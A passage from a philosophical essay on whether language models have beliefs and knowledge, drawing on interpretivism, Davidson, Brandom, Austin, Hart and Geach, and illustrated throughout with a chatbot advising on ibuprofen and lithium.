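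In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita presses the common objection that interpretivism attributes mental states to too many artificial systems. Interpretivists can exclude a thermostat, because saying "it believes the room is cold" predicts nothing that a description of the switch does not. A chess program is harder to exclude, because the easiest way to predict its next move is to ask what it should do to win. Interpretivists could say that the program has a few beliefs about chess, or they could require a believer to have beliefs about many subjects, but that requirement does not follow from efficient prediction alone.

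### Why the subject must be largely rational

Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, reached a similar view by asking how anyone could understand a complete stranger. As Chalmers describes the project in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the interpreter is given only the facts about someone's behaviour and has to work out their beliefs, their desires and the meanings of their words all at once.

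Interpretation is difficult because what people say depends on both what they believe and what their words mean. Suppose a stranger says "blick" whenever it starts to rain. The word may mean "rain", but it could also mean "sunshine" if he is always wrong about the weather. The interpreter has to start by assuming that the stranger is mostly right about obvious things and that his beliefs mostly fit together. Davidson thought this assumption must be true of anyone who has beliefs. On his view, a person can be wrong about something only if they have enough true beliefs to make it clear what they are wrong about, so no creature could have beliefs that were nearly all false or incoherent.

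A chatbot might wrongly say that ibuprofen is safe to take with lithium. This is a mistake about ibuprofen because most of what the chatbot says using the word is true of the drug: it is a painkiller, it reduces inflammation, and Advil contains it. If the chatbot instead said that ibuprofen is a river in Peru, and nothing else it said using the word fit the drug, an interpreter would have no reason to think that any of these sentences were about a painkiller.

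### Whether a norm can find a fact

An interpreter who starts from what a system ought to believe can still end up with a factual claim about it, not just a judgment about how well it is doing. People often use norms to discover facts. For example, we can predict a grandmaster's next move by using chess theory to work out the best move available. Although the theory is about what she ought to play, the prediction that she will play it is still true or false.

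Smolin and Wilder used a norm in this way to look for beliefs in language models. They took 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and how social science experiments turned out. For each case they asked a model 16 questions. Some asked for a probability and others asked for a decision, such as whether to order a test. They then assumed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers, and that for each decision

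log-odds of choosing the action = α + β × log-odds(z), with β greater than 0

The constants α and β are fixed for each question, while z varies from case to case. Because β is positive, a model that is more confident that a patient is ill must be more likely to order the test. This requirement comes from decision theory, the study of how a rational agent would choose.

Smolin and Wilder estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered cases correctly between 80% and 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Using two numbers for z did not detectably improve them. The norm fitted some models badly, so a good fit is informative about the model.

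The norm not only guides the search but can also affect which interpretation is chosen. When the busy pharmacist recommends Advil Cold and Flu to a man on lithium, an interpreter could say that she thought it was safe for him, or that she thought it was risky and recommended it by mistake. Dennett accepted that two interpretations may fit someone's behaviour about equally well, each treating different parts of it as noise, and that there may be no further fact that decides between them. An interpreter who prefers the second because it makes the pharmacist more sensible is relying partly on her own standard of good sense.

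This makes some attributions indeterminate, but the rest can still be descriptions. Davidson compared attributing beliefs to measuring length. We can assign lengths to things only if they obey certain rules. For example, if one rod is longer than a second and the second is longer than a third, the first must be longer than the third. Nobody concludes from this that lengths are not facts. The comparison is imperfect, because a person with contradictory beliefs has made a mistake, while a rod that broke the rule would not be at fault. Even so, the interpreter uses the standard only to decide what the person believes. When a prediction fails, she corrects her interpretation, while a scorekeeper in Brandom's game would expect the speaker to correct the claim.

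### From conversation to a whole mind

If conversation is good evidence of belief, language models provide a great deal of it. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent, with knowledge, beliefs, desires and plans. They start from what anyone can observe: people ask it for the capital of France, and it understands the question and answers correctly. They then add principles that connect one mental feature to another:

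- Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean.
- Anything that can be relied on to get many different questions about a subject right has some knowledge of that subject.
- Anything that knows something also believes it.
- Anything that answers questions performs actions, and therefore has intentions and goals.
- Anything that can choose actions to reach its goals, and answers to fit questions, can reason.

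By these steps, a chatbot that reliably answers questions about drug interactions knows about lithium and believes what it says about the drug. Millière and Buckner place this argument close to interpretivism, but Cappelen and Dever treat the conversation as evidence of belief, as a knife in Jones's hand is evidence that he committed the murder. They do not claim that belief consists in behaving a certain way.

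Someone could accept that the chatbot answers questions but deny that it knows anything. Cappelen and Dever reply that teachers set exams because correct answers show what students know, and that without knowledge the chatbot's run of correct answers would look like a fluke. The second point is too strong, because a thermometer's correct readings are not a fluke even though it knows nothing about the temperature.

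A more thorough sceptic denies that the chatbot understands or answers anything. Cappelen and Dever reply that people are excellent detectors of minds, that many people who use language models judge that the models say and believe things, and that we should accept such strong evidence unless something counts against it. They suspect that the first premise is the most controversial. They defend it by observing that people almost never mistake a tree for a speaker or a neighbour for a mindless object, and they put our accuracy at well over 99%. Even ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot with canned replies, did not fool people for long. After four of its sentences, a vice-president who did not know it was a program wrote "this is ridiculous" and asked to talk in person.

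This premise is the weakest in the argument. People built up their excellent record of telling which things have minds among neighbours, dogs and refrigerators, in a world where almost nothing without a mind could hold a conversation. Henry was also reliable at recognising barns until he drove into a district full of barn facades. Language models may put people in a similar position, because developers train them on human writing to produce text that reads like it. Cappelen and Dever anticipate the objection that we detect people and merely infer that they have minds, and reply that we readily attribute minds to fictional creatures with very different bodies. But authors usually let readers know that such creatures have minds, so readers do not have to detect them.

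### Arguments for dismissing the attributions

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, assess two ways of arguing that people who attribute minds to language models are mistaken. One appeals to the models' failures. A model with a certain ability should succeed at every kind of task for which that ability is enough. It fails at some of them, so we should be less confident that it has the ability, even where it succeeds.

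The weakest premise is that a system with an ability should always show it. Many language models miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry", but they may have received the word as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", with no separate letters to count. People also make odd mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. A chatbot that warns against ibuprofen and recommends Advil Cold and Flu might likewise believe the warning but fail to connect the brand with its ingredient.

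Anyone could excuse any failure this way, so the excuse needs evidence of its own. The token explanation implies that a model will struggle with other spelling questions too. If the chatbot failed to connect the brand with the ingredient, it should answer correctly once someone tells it what the product contains. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that a catastrophic pattern of errors would be strong evidence against an ability.

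The other kind of argument appeals to how models came about or how they work. In one version, training to predict text fully explains why the chatbot warned the patient, so we need not add a belief. This assumes that the two explanations compete and that the one without beliefs is better. The first assumption is the weaker. We can explain why a patient put down a box of Advil by her beliefs or by her neurons, and most people think both explanations can be correct. The explanation from training is simpler, since it posits no mental states, but it is less informative. A chatbot that predicts the next token could either warn against ibuprofen or recommend it, whereas if we attribute to it the belief that ibuprofen is risky, we expect it to warn about Advil too.

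In another version of the argument, the history of language models rules out mental states altogether. For example, some critics say that understanding language requires a history of sharing thoughts with listeners, and that the models lack this history. Grzankowski and colleagues doubt that critics can establish either claim. Training on human ratings may teach a model something about what people think and want. The claim that understanding requires such a history seems even weaker, because cognitive scientists have not settled what understanding requires.

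After answering both arguments, Grzankowski and colleagues defend a position they call modest inflationism. They think the widespread habit of attributing beliefs to language models is some evidence that the models have them, because on some plausible theories belief requires little. They urge more caution about consciousness, which seems to require more. They do not claim that any of the undemanding theories is true, so they have to explain why meeting the conditions of a theory that may be false should be any evidence of belief.

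They answer that such a theory may be incomplete as an account of human belief and still describe a simpler mental state. They call one candidate "F-belief", after the philosopher Jerry Fodor: an internal state with a content and the right causes and effects. The weakest step is the claim that this simpler state is mental. Brandom wrote "knowledge*" for what a parrot shares with a person because he thought it was not knowledge, and he could write "belief*" here for the same reason. Also, if F-belief is an internal state, conversation alone cannot establish that a model has it, and investigators would have to look inside the model. Chalmers avoids the dispute over the word "belief" with his term "quasi-belief". In his sense, a chatbot has quasi-beliefs if its behaviour can be interpreted as a believer's, whether or not it really believes anything.

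### A reworded question, a quack and a lookup table

For interpretivists, a chatbot that changes its answer when a patient rewords her question may still have a stable belief. If it warns against ibuprofen and then recommends Advil, they can say that it believes ibuprofen is unsafe for her but lacks the information that Advil is ibuprofen. But if "Is ibuprofen safe with lithium?" gets one answer and "Can I take ibuprofen while I'm on lithium?" gets the opposite, and the pattern continues across similar pairs, no sensible set of beliefs predicts the replies. The wording of the questions predicts them better, so attributing a belief to the chatbot would explain nothing.

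Smolin and Wilder found an intermediate case. They put the same decision to models in three ways:

- Recommend a kidney test if the probability of disease is above one third.
- Recommend it if the benefits outweigh the costs, where missing a case of the disease is twice as bad as a false alarm.
- Accept a bet that gains two points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise.

Someone who thinks the probability is 40% and cares only about the average result should say yes each time. The bet, for example, gains 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 points on average. Weaker models often needed more confidence to accept the bet than to follow the other instructions, so their answers could conflict. But their answers to all three still rose and fell with the same estimate of z. Smolin and Wilder conclude that even these models have degrees of belief, but turn them into decisions differently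 depending on how the question is put. These differences largely disappeared in the most capable of the three models they compared in detail.

When a model plays a character, it is unclear whose beliefs we are attributing. If a chatbot plays the quack who recommends ibuprofen to everybody, we can predict its replies very well by attributing the belief that ibuprofen is harmless. Keeling and Street discuss a similar case in which two people play Dungeons and Dragons. Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen, who snaps at bards, and Callum plays Cadenza the Bard, who answers every question by rambling about the meaning of life. We can predict much of the game from what the two characters believe and want. Keeling and Street nevertheless deny that the characters have minds, because the players' two minds explain the game more simply and robustly than four minds would.

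They reach a different conclusion about characters in conversations with chatbots. They argue that the character exists in the exchange between user and model, in which each models the other, and that its mental states are real patterns because nothing at a lower level predicts the conversation as efficiently. Since the character is not inside any one model, it could persist even if several models took turns producing its replies, contrary to Birch's view. They present this as a plausible consequence of interpretivism, without claiming that interpretivism is true.

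The quack looks more like the Ruthless Queen. Suppose the patient writes, "Stop playing for a moment. Should I really take it?" and the chatbot replies that she should not. We can predict both this reply and the quack's earlier one if we posit a single believer who thinks ibuprofen is risky and is playing a quack. From the quack's own beliefs, we could predict only the earlier reply. The case for treating the character as the believer would be stronger if no such question could make the chatbot drop the character. This may be true of the default assistant, since the chatbot usually keeps answering as the assistant when a user asks it to drop the act. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) develops the position that all talk with chatbots is make-believe, and people who hold it would deny that even the assistant's claims are its own.

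Ned Block devised a harder case in 1981. His imaginary machine stores every sensible conversation of a certain length and replies only by looking up what comes next. If it gave the same replies as a chatbot, anyone who judged by behaviour alone would have to credit both with the same beliefs. Cappelen and Dever can admit that the machine has no beliefs, since behaviour can be good evidence of belief even if it could in principle mislead. Dennett and Davidson cannot give this answer if belief consists in fitting the interpretation.

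Nobody could build Block's machine. If there were only ten sensible tokens at each point in a hundred-token conversation, it would have to store 10<sup>100</sup> conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Language models are not tables of this kind either. As Millière and Buckner point out, they memorise some passages, but their capacity to do so is limited and they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. These facts distinguish chatbots from Block's machine, but they don't show that behaviour is all there is to belief.

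An interpretivist could allow the interpreter more evidence. The philosopher David Lewis proposed a version of Davidson's project in which the interpreter starts from all the physical facts about a person. Facts about how a machine produces its replies could then rule out the table as a believer. This moves interpretivism closer to the view that belief is a state inside the system. Another response follows from Keeling and Street's point about the Dungeons and Dragons players. People had to decide which conversations were sensible, and their beliefs may explain the table's replies without any need to attribute beliefs to the table.

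A chatbot's replies might be explained in the same way, by the beliefs of the people who wrote its training texts. Lederman and Mahowald defend a similar view for much of what language models produce. On this view, models transmit what people have written, as a printing press does, and even a new sentence can take its meaning from human writing. But models can also make up a name for something new, such as part of a picture they have just drawn in keyboard characters. No earlier writer used that name for that thing, so it is hard to see whose intention connects the two if the model has none. The lithium warning doesn't raise this problem, because thousands of people had already written it down.

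### Attributions that shape the believer

The philosophers Victoria McGeer and Tadeusz Zawidzki think that people use attributions for much more than prediction. On their regulative view, people learn to behave in ways that others can make sense of, and hold one another to it. If a colleague tells the pharmacist, "You know that's risky for patients on lithium," the remark reminds her of what someone who knows this is supposed to do, and next time she checks the label. The attribution then predicts her behaviour better than before, partly because her colleague made it. Zawidzki calls such practices mindshaping, and argues that people would be much worse at reading one another's minds if they had not first shaped them to be readable.

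This explains why assuming that people are rational works as well as it does, without making their rationality a coincidence or merely the interpreter's preference. It also connects the two readings over time, because a standard that people hold the pharmacist to becomes, with practice, a fact about how she behaves.

Some developers train an assistant on a written description of the character they want it to have. If the description says that the assistant takes care over medical advice and admits uncertainty, and training succeeds, people can then predict its replies by treating it as careful and candid. *The Artificial Self* comes close to the regulative view when it describes AI systems as shaped by what other people expect of them and what they expect of themselves. Keeling and Street likewise say that a user and a language model each try to make their behaviour predictable to the other.

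In both cases the description comes first and the behaviour changes to fit it. The pharmacist changes her behaviour because she understands what her colleague expects and accepts that she fell short. She could also object that the product doesn't contain ibuprofen, and her colleague would then have to change his mind. The assistant's behaviour changes because a training algorithm adjusts its weights until its replies fit the description, much as a gardener trains a pear tree against a wall to match a drawing. This works whether or not the assistant accepts the description, and any objection it outputs has no effect unless the developers decide to act on it.

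A closer parallel arises within a conversation. A patient can remind the chatbot that it has already called ibuprofen risky, and it may then withdraw its recommendation of Advil because the two conflict. The reminder affects the reply through its content, as the colleague's remark did. But the conversation doesn't change the chatbot's weights, so the correction doesn't carry over to the next patient as the pharmacist's does to her next customer. The change could last only if the developers used that conversation in training.

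## Whether assigning a standing can also be stating a fact

When a colleague tells the pharmacist "You know that's risky for patients on lithium", he seems both to hold her to a standard and to say something about her that is true or false. If so, the descriptive and status readings may not be rivals. The case for treating them as rivals rests on a short argument about what happens when people call someone a knower.

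Suppose a hospital ward uses a chatbot to work out doses, and a nurse normally checks each one against a reference book. The pharmacist tells her, "The model knows the dose."

1. Anyone who calls a speaker a knower licenses other people to rely on what the speaker claims.
2. No empirical description by itself licenses anyone to rely on anything.
3. So calling a speaker a knower is not describing it.

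If the nurse relied on the model and the dose was wrong, she could fairly complain to the pharmacist. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* reports proposals that knowledge is the norm of assertion and of action, which means, roughly, that people should assert and act on only what they know. If that is right, telling the nurse that the model knows the dose also tells her that she may act on it. A description seems not to tell her this. Suppose a log of tests shows that the model got 995 out of 1,000 doses right. The nurse could understand the whole log and still ask whether she may skip the check, because the answer depends on how much harm the five wrong doses would have done.

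Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. They show that the pharmacist's remark does something a description alone does not, but the remark might also describe the model. A doctor who tells a patient "You're well enough to go home" both discharges him and reports on his health.

The premise about licensing also has exceptions. A security guard who says "The burglar knows the code to the medicine cabinet" agrees with the burglar about the code, but she is warning her listeners, not inviting them to rely on him. This suggests that the licence comes partly from the circumstances in which people say "knows".

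### A goal in football

In football, a team scores a goal when the whole ball crosses the line between the posts and under the bar, provided the team has not broken the rules. A goal is a standing, which puts the team one up and gives the other side the kick-off, and nobody could learn this by studying how the ball moved. But it is also a fact that Germany scored seven goals against Brazil in the semi-final of the 2014 World Cup.

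The example shows how a description can affect what people may do. "The ball crossed the line" implies that a team has scored only when the rules of football are already in force. A ward could likewise have a rule that staff may rely on any source that makes fewer than ten mistakes in a thousand test doses. The nurse could then rely on the source on the basis of the log alone.

The pharmacist who treats the model as knowing a dose is like a spectator with a good view of the goal line, who is reporting something when she says that the ball went in. Someone who thinks the readings exclude each other might compare the pharmacist to the referee instead, because the referee awards the goal. But a referee's decision sets the score even when it is wrong. At the 2010 World Cup, a shot by England's Frank Lampard came down well behind Germany's goal line, but the referee let play continue and the score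 stayed as it was. The pharmacist has no such power. If the dose is wrong, the model did not know it, even if everyone on the ward treats the model as knowing it.

Unlike football, knowledge has no rulebook. Two pharmacists who agree about every entry in the log may still disagree about whether five mistakes in a thousand are few enough to count as knowledge. A pharmacist who says that the model knows is therefore taking a side about the standard, but the rest of what she says can still be a report on the model.

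A standard may also come from facts about how people behave. In *Speech Acts*, Ball argues that assertion is a natural kind even though a norm defines it. He starts from the natural features of normal assertions and derives the rule that people should assert only what they know.

### Two concepts and one property

"Water" and "H<sub>2</sub>O" are different concepts, since people had the first for thousands of years before anyone had the second, but they pick out the same substance. "Knows the dose" and "has a reliably produced true belief about the dose" might likewise pick out the same property. The pharmacist would then assign a standing by using the first concept, and an engineer would measure the same property using the second.

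This possibility is compatible with the best-known argument that talk of knowing is irreducible, which McDowell finds in both Sellars and Davidson. According to that argument, explaining a belief or an action by what made it reasonable is so unlike any other kind of explanation that there is no prospect of spelling out its concepts in terms of concepts made for other purposes. The argument is about the content of concepts, and two concepts with different contents can still pick out the same property. McDowell once wrote as if the only alternative were to explain things by laws of nature, but he now treats such laws as just one vivid contrast, which leaves room for the explanations that biologists give.

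A defender of the status reading can fairly ask for evidence that they do. Chemists had good reason to identify water with H<sub>2</sub>O, because its molecular structure explains why water boils, freezes and dissolves salt as it does. Reliability explains why a knower is usually right, but it is less clear how it could explain why someone who faces a good objection ought to answer it or withdraw her claim, which the status reading treats as central. So the comparison with water undermines the argument for exclusion but doesn't show that the descriptive reading is correct.

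### Epistemic facts

Sellars denied only that calling a state one of knowing is an "empirical description". He still spoke of "epistemic facts", which he contrasted with natural facts. McDowell suggests that Sellars's comparison with ethics may have skewed his wording. Some philosophers who refuse to define goodness in natural terms also hold that moral judgments do not state facts, but Sellars did not say this about judgments of knowledge.

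McDowell concludes that, given Sellars's own views, it would be awkward to say that people who state epistemic facts cannot be describing anything. People can also learn such facts from experience. A pharmacist who works beside a trainee for a month may find out that the trainee knows the usual doses. McDowell sees no clear reason to deny that a judgment based on such experience is empirical, and he asks why, if it is, we should not call it a description.

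If "description" covers any statement of fact, "The model knows the dose" can describe the model on both readings. The word then doesn't separate the two readings, but they still differ on which fact the sentence states. On the descriptive reading, an engineer could establish the fact without thinking about who owes whom a reason. On the status reading, the engineer's results could be evidence that the model has a right to its claim, but someone would still have to judge whether that evidence was good enough.

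### Austin and Hart on sentences that do not describe

Some philosophers at Oxford in the 1940s held a bolder view, that many sentences that look like descriptions are used to do something else. In *Other Minds* (1946), J. L. Austin compared saying "I know" with saying "I promise". A man who says he fully intends to come tells his friends about his state of mind, but if he promises to come, he binds himself to them. Austin thought that "I know" goes beyond "I'm quite sure" in the same way. It does not report a stronger state than being sure, because he thought there was none. Someone who says "I know" gives others his authority for the claim, so they may then say that they know it too, at second hand, whereas "I'm sure" leaves them to decide whether to accept it. If he said "I know" lightly, he may be to blame for the trouble that follows. Austin called the assumption that "I know" is a descriptive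 phrase an example of the "descriptive fallacy".

"I promise" and "I know" differ in an obvious way, because a man who fails to come still promised, but a man whose claim turns out false never knew it. Austin replied that the contrast is more apparent than real, since in both cases the complaint is about what the man said. Vaccarino Bremner (2020), in *‘When (you say you) know, you can’t be wrong’*, defends him by separating knowing something from saying that one knows it. On her reading, Austin agrees that the man did not know, but holds that by saying "I know" he made a commitment to his listeners, and they can hold him to it even if he was mistaken.

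This defence makes Austin's view more plausible, but only by making it a view about a speech act rather than about knowledge. Austin also restricted his view to the first person and the present tense. He pointed out that "He promises" describes someone else's promise. "The model knows the dose" is also in the third person, so his account does not show that the sentence isn't a description. The pharmacist does stake some of her own authority when she says it to the nurse, but that is a fact about her rather than about the model.

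The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a similar proposal in 1949 about sentences such as "He did it". Duarte d'Almeida (2016), in *Geach and Ascriptivism*, sets out Hart's reasoning. Suppose people see Smith strike a woman and say, "Smith hit her." They then learn that he was hammering in a nail when she got in the way, or that a bully forced him to do it. They take back the remark or qualify it, although Smith did strike her. Hart concluded that the remark had held Smith responsible for what they saw, and had not simply described it.

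Hart took the idea from the law. To make a contract in England, two parties must meet several conditions, including offer and acceptance. A student who has learned these conditions must still learn what can defeat a contract that meets them all, such as fraud. Hart called concepts like contract defeasible and thought the concept of action was one of them.

### "If the model knows the dose, we can skip the check"

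Geach (1960), in *Ascriptivism*, named Hart's kind of view and tried to refute it. In his story, a man fell out of a coconut palm and killed a bystander, whose brother demanded the culprit's life. The chief ordered the culprit to stand under the palm and invited the brother to climb up and fall on him, but the brother declined. Geach took this to show that the brother knew the difference between falling on someone by accident and doing it on purpose, even though he blamed the man either way. Similarly, a ward could forbid its staff to rely on any chatbot, and the staff could still tell one that has the right dose from one that is guessing.

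Geach's main argument is about the difference between calling a thing something and using the same word of it in part of a longer sentence. The pharmacist might reason like this:

1. If the model knows the dose, we can skip the check.
2. The model knows the dose.
3. So we can skip the check.

In the second line, she may be licensing the nurse to rely on the model. She is not doing so in the first line, which she could follow by saying that the model is hopeless at doses. The argument is plainly valid, so "knows the dose" must mean the same thing in both lines. Otherwise the argument would equivocate, like one that confused river banks with savings banks. The act of licensing therefore cannot give the phrase its meaning, because she does not perform that act in the first line.

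In *Assertion* (1965), Geach used an example of this kind against Austin. A man says that he knows Smith's Vermeer is a forgery, that he is no art expert, and that if a non-expert knows this, the forgery must be very clumsy. He concludes that it is very clumsy. "I know" is a premise in this argument, and Austin had not explained how giving one's word could be a premise. Vaccarino Bremner replies that philosophers would struggle to find such reasoning in ordinary life, and that an account of "I know" should start from typical uses. But the pharmacist's first line is the kind of thing people say at work every day.

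A cautious manager could sensibly reject the sentence "If the model knows the dose, staff may act on it without a check." She could say that staff must check every dose, however much the model knows. This is a problem for the view that "The model knows the dose" simply means that people may rely on the model for the dose. On that view, the sentence she rejects comes close to saying that if staff may rely on the model, they may rely on it. Her objection makes sense only if the model's knowing the dose is different from staff having permission to act without a check.

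Duarte d'Almeida thinks that Geach's objection proves less than Geach supposed. A philosopher may claim both that people who say "He did it" are typically holding someone responsible and that we cannot explain what the sentence means by treating it as a description. Geach refuted the inference from the first claim to the second, but the philosopher might have other grounds for the second. Hart's own ground was the word "unless", so Duarte d'Almeida argues that Hart was wrong to disown his paper because of Geach. Austin did not always make that inference either. He observed that telling a man he is a cuckold may insult him and also be true or false.

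The argument for exclusion, however, starts from what people do when they call someone a knower and concludes that they are not describing anyone. Geach's objection and Austin's cuckold example are therefore together enough to defeat it, though some other argument might show that talk of knowing is not descriptive.

### Expressivists and inferentialists

Expressivists explain what a normative sentence means by the state of mind it expresses. According to Chrisman's *Inferentialism as an Alternative to Expressivism*, this view attracts people because observation and science do not seem to reveal what anyone ought to do or think, so many philosophers conclude that "ought" statements get their meaning from attitudes that resemble desires. In *From Epistemic Contextualism to Epistemic Expressivism* (2007), Chrisman proposed an account of this kind for knowledge.

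On his account, someone who says that the model knows the dose expresses a state with two parts: a belief that certain norms entitle the model to its true belief about the dose, and her acceptance of those norms. A visiting inspector who thought the ward's standards were too low could share the belief without accepting the norms, and would say only that the model knows the dose by the ward's standards.

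Expressivists often say that the pharmacist's "if" sentence expresses an attitude towards combinations of other attitudes. Someone who accepts it opposes combining credit to the model for knowledge with continued insistence on the check. If she does both, her attitudes clash, and this clash is supposed to explain why the reasoning is valid.

Expressivists have found denials harder to explain. A pharmacist who has never tested the model has not credited it with knowing the dose, but has not denied that it knows the dose either. Expressivists therefore need a separate attitude for the denial to express, and they have to explain why that attitude conflicts with crediting the model in the way that contradictory beliefs conflict.

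Chrisman's two-part account can avoid much of this trouble. "The ward's norms entitle the model to its true belief about the dose" can go into an "if" clause, a denial or a question like any other description, as long as the norms stay the same throughout. But then the belief part of the account alone explains the sentence's logical behavior. The pharmacist's sentence states a fact about the model relative to a standard, and her attitude adds only that she accepts the standard. This is a good answer to Geach, and accepting it means giving up the idea that the two readings exclude each other.

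Chrisman came to prefer inferentialism, Brandom's approach to meaning. Chrisman (2010) explains in *Expressivism, Inferentialism, and the Theory of Meaning* that inferentialists agree with expressivists that the meaning of an ethical claim does not come from what it represents. Their approach is easy to apply to knowledge. If the model knows that the dose is 500 milligrams, then the dose is 500 milligrams and the model is entitled to say so. A good record supports the claim to knowledge, and a wrong answer to a reworded question counts against it. The words keep this inferential role inside an "if" clause, so the pharmacist's reasoning is valid. The account also explains the licence, because a nurse who accepts that the model knows the dose must accept that the dose is correct, which gives her a reason to act on it.

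An inferentialist can also call it a fact that the model knows the dose, since on her view this just repeats the claim that it does. But she can say the same about any claim she accepts, including one about the level of lithium in a patient's blood. Calling both facts does not distinguish them, so if she wants to keep Sellars's contrast between the two claims, she has to find it in the reasons people can give for each.

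### Two copies of one model

A hypothetical case with two copies of one model makes it easier to see what each reading implies. A hospital installs one copy on its wards. Its pharmacists have tested the model on a thousand questions about medicines, they read its answers every week, and they will withdraw it if it makes a serious mistake. The makers of a novelty app install the other copy and print its replies in a speech bubble beside a cartoon pirate. Nobody there checks anything. Both copies have the same weights and standing instructions, always pick the most probable token, and receive the same questions. The hospital has not yet had to correct anything. Both copies reply that ibuprofen can raise lithium levels.

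On the descriptive reading of belief, either both copies believe this or neither does, because they go through the same states and have the same dispositions. Even those who think belief requires truth as its standard should agree, since the copies share a training history.

The descriptive reading of knowledge gives the same result for both copies if they are equally reliable. With different details, they might not be. If the app's users mostly asked trick questions, its copy could be in the position of Henry among the barn facades. If "it" refers to the whole product, the hospital's version includes pharmacists who would catch some errors. But an engineer could measure these differences, since they are differences in how often each version gives right answers.

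The status reading's implications for knowledge depend on where standing comes from. If an institution confers it, the hospital's copy of the AI system knows about lithium and the pirate's copy does not. This makes knowledge too much like a driving licence, which one of two equally good drivers may lack even though both know how to drive.

A scorekeeper of Brandom's kind would reach a different verdict. When a hospital pharmacist learns that the app runs an identical copy, her thousand tests become evidence about that copy too, and it would be inconsistent to treat only one of them as entitled to the answer. Until then, she has no reason to trust the pirated copy. The hospital's tests change what she is in a position to say about each copy, without giving one copy knowledge that the other lacks.

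The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Contextualism* explains that, for contextualists, what people express by saying "knows" depends partly on their own situation, and the standard typically rises with what is at stake for them. A nurse with a patient waiting might then be right to say that the hospital's copy doesn't know, while someone playing with the app over lunch might be right to say that the unchecked, pirated copy does. The verdicts would differ only because different people were judging. If the nurse judged both copies, she would reach the same verdict on each.

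The status reading separates the copies most sharply over belief. An actor who shouts "Fire!" on stage is not warning the audience, and the pirate's users may not take its replies as sincere claims either. If believing something means being committed to it, and if a model can be committed to anything, then the hospital's copy may believe that ibuprofen raises lithium levels while the pirate's copy does not, though nothing inside them differs. That would be odd, since a pharmacist who takes a weekend job as a clown still believes what she did about lithium while she performs. Her commitments do change with the role, because nobody holds a clown to her jokes. The case therefore favours treating belief as a state of the system and keeping the status reading for what a speaker is answerable for and has a right to claim.

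### Standing that depends on facts

On a mixed view, a knower's standing depends on facts that people can describe, but no description of those facts amounts to saying that the knower has that standing. If two situations matched in every describable respect, including who had tested the model and what they had found, the model would have the same standing in both. But someone could know all these facts and still have to judge whether they were enough for knowledge.

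Hart's "unless" shows what such a standing might look like. The model knows the dose if its answer is true, it gives the same answer when the question is reworded, and its record is good, unless something undermines that record. For example, the test questions and answers may have been in its training text, or someone may have tampered with its instructions. Each such exception is a matter of fact, but nobody can list them all in advance. The pharmacist could say that the model knows, then learn about the training text and withdraw her remark, even though she had reported the thousand test results correctly.

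An open list does not by itself show that knowing is more than a describable fact. Duarte d'Almeida points out that Hart conflated two claims about a concept: that it has no definition in terms of necessary and sufficient conditions, and that it is not descriptive. "Bald" has no exact definition either, but it still describes people's heads. To show that standing is irreducible, the mixed view needs the argument that McDowell finds in Sellars and Davidson.

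The main difficulty for the mixed view is to explain why standing depends on the describable facts. If standing is something more than those facts, it is puzzling that two situations alike in all of them must also be alike in standing. In football, the adopted rules explain why goals depend on where the ball goes. If accepted norms explained in the same way why knowledge depends on the facts, a company could turn its chatbot into a knower by persuading everyone to accept a lower standard. Defenders of the mixed view could say instead that some norms are correct whether or not people accept them, but then they must explain what makes those norms correct. The most natural answer is that people who follow them tend to arrive at the truth. A reliabilist would say much the same, and would add that standing can be reduced to the describable facts.

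## Whether a language model can be committed to what it says

If a leaflet about lithium contains a mistake, patients complain to the publisher, because nobody thinks the leaflet itself has made a claim. A pharmacist who says the same words is answerable for them. On the status reading, a chatbot that warns a patient about ibuprofen can know anything only if it is more like the pharmacist than the leaflet in this respect.

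### Following a rule and behaving regularly

Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, defends the view that language models make no commitments. The work under discussion argues that models remain outside the space of reasons, and Sambrotta agrees. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To be committed to a claim, a speaker must be able to follow the norms of inference that settle what follows from it and what counts against it.
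2. A language model only conforms to statistical regularities in the order of words.
3. Conforming to a regularity is not the same as following a norm.
4. So a language model is not committed to anything it says.

The third premise comes from Wittgenstein, by way of Brandom. In one of Wittgenstein's examples, a teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1000, then continues 1004, 1008. The teacher says the pupil has made a mistake, but everything he wrote fits the regularity of adding 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that. Brandom calls the view that following a rule is only behaving regularly "regularism". On that view, anything the pupil wrote would follow some rule, so he could never make a mistake.

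Regulism, Brandom's name for the view that people follow a rule by consulting a statement of it, fails because it leads to an infinite regress. A pupil can misapply the instruction "add 2", so he would need a second rule for applying the first, then a third for applying the second. At some point people must apply a rule correctly without consulting another. Brandom concludes that correctness depends on a social practice in which people treat what someone does as right or wrong.

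If he is right, it is hard to see why a model's statistical workings should disqualify it. *If God Looked Into AIs* (Sambrotta 2023) takes its title from Wittgenstein's remark that if God had looked into our minds, he could not have seen there whom we were speaking of. It argues that following a rule has nothing to do with inner representations, so nobody can show that a computer follows a rule by pointing to its program. By the same reasoning, the program can't be used to show that it doesn't. The pupil can add 2 even though his neurons also obey regularities. Marchettoni (2025) likewise argues from Brandom's premises that the extreme complexity of neural networks does not prevent AI systems from being rational agents. On this view, any system that can take part in exchanging reasons has a place among reasons.

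The second premise is more plausible as a claim about how people train and use models. It would then mean that nobody has brought the model into a practice where others hold it to norms of inference.

### What post-training corrects

During pretraining, if a text recommends ibuprofen to people on lithium, a model that predicts a warning instead counts as wrong. Sambrotta's description fits this stage, because predictions are judged only by whether they match what people happened to write.

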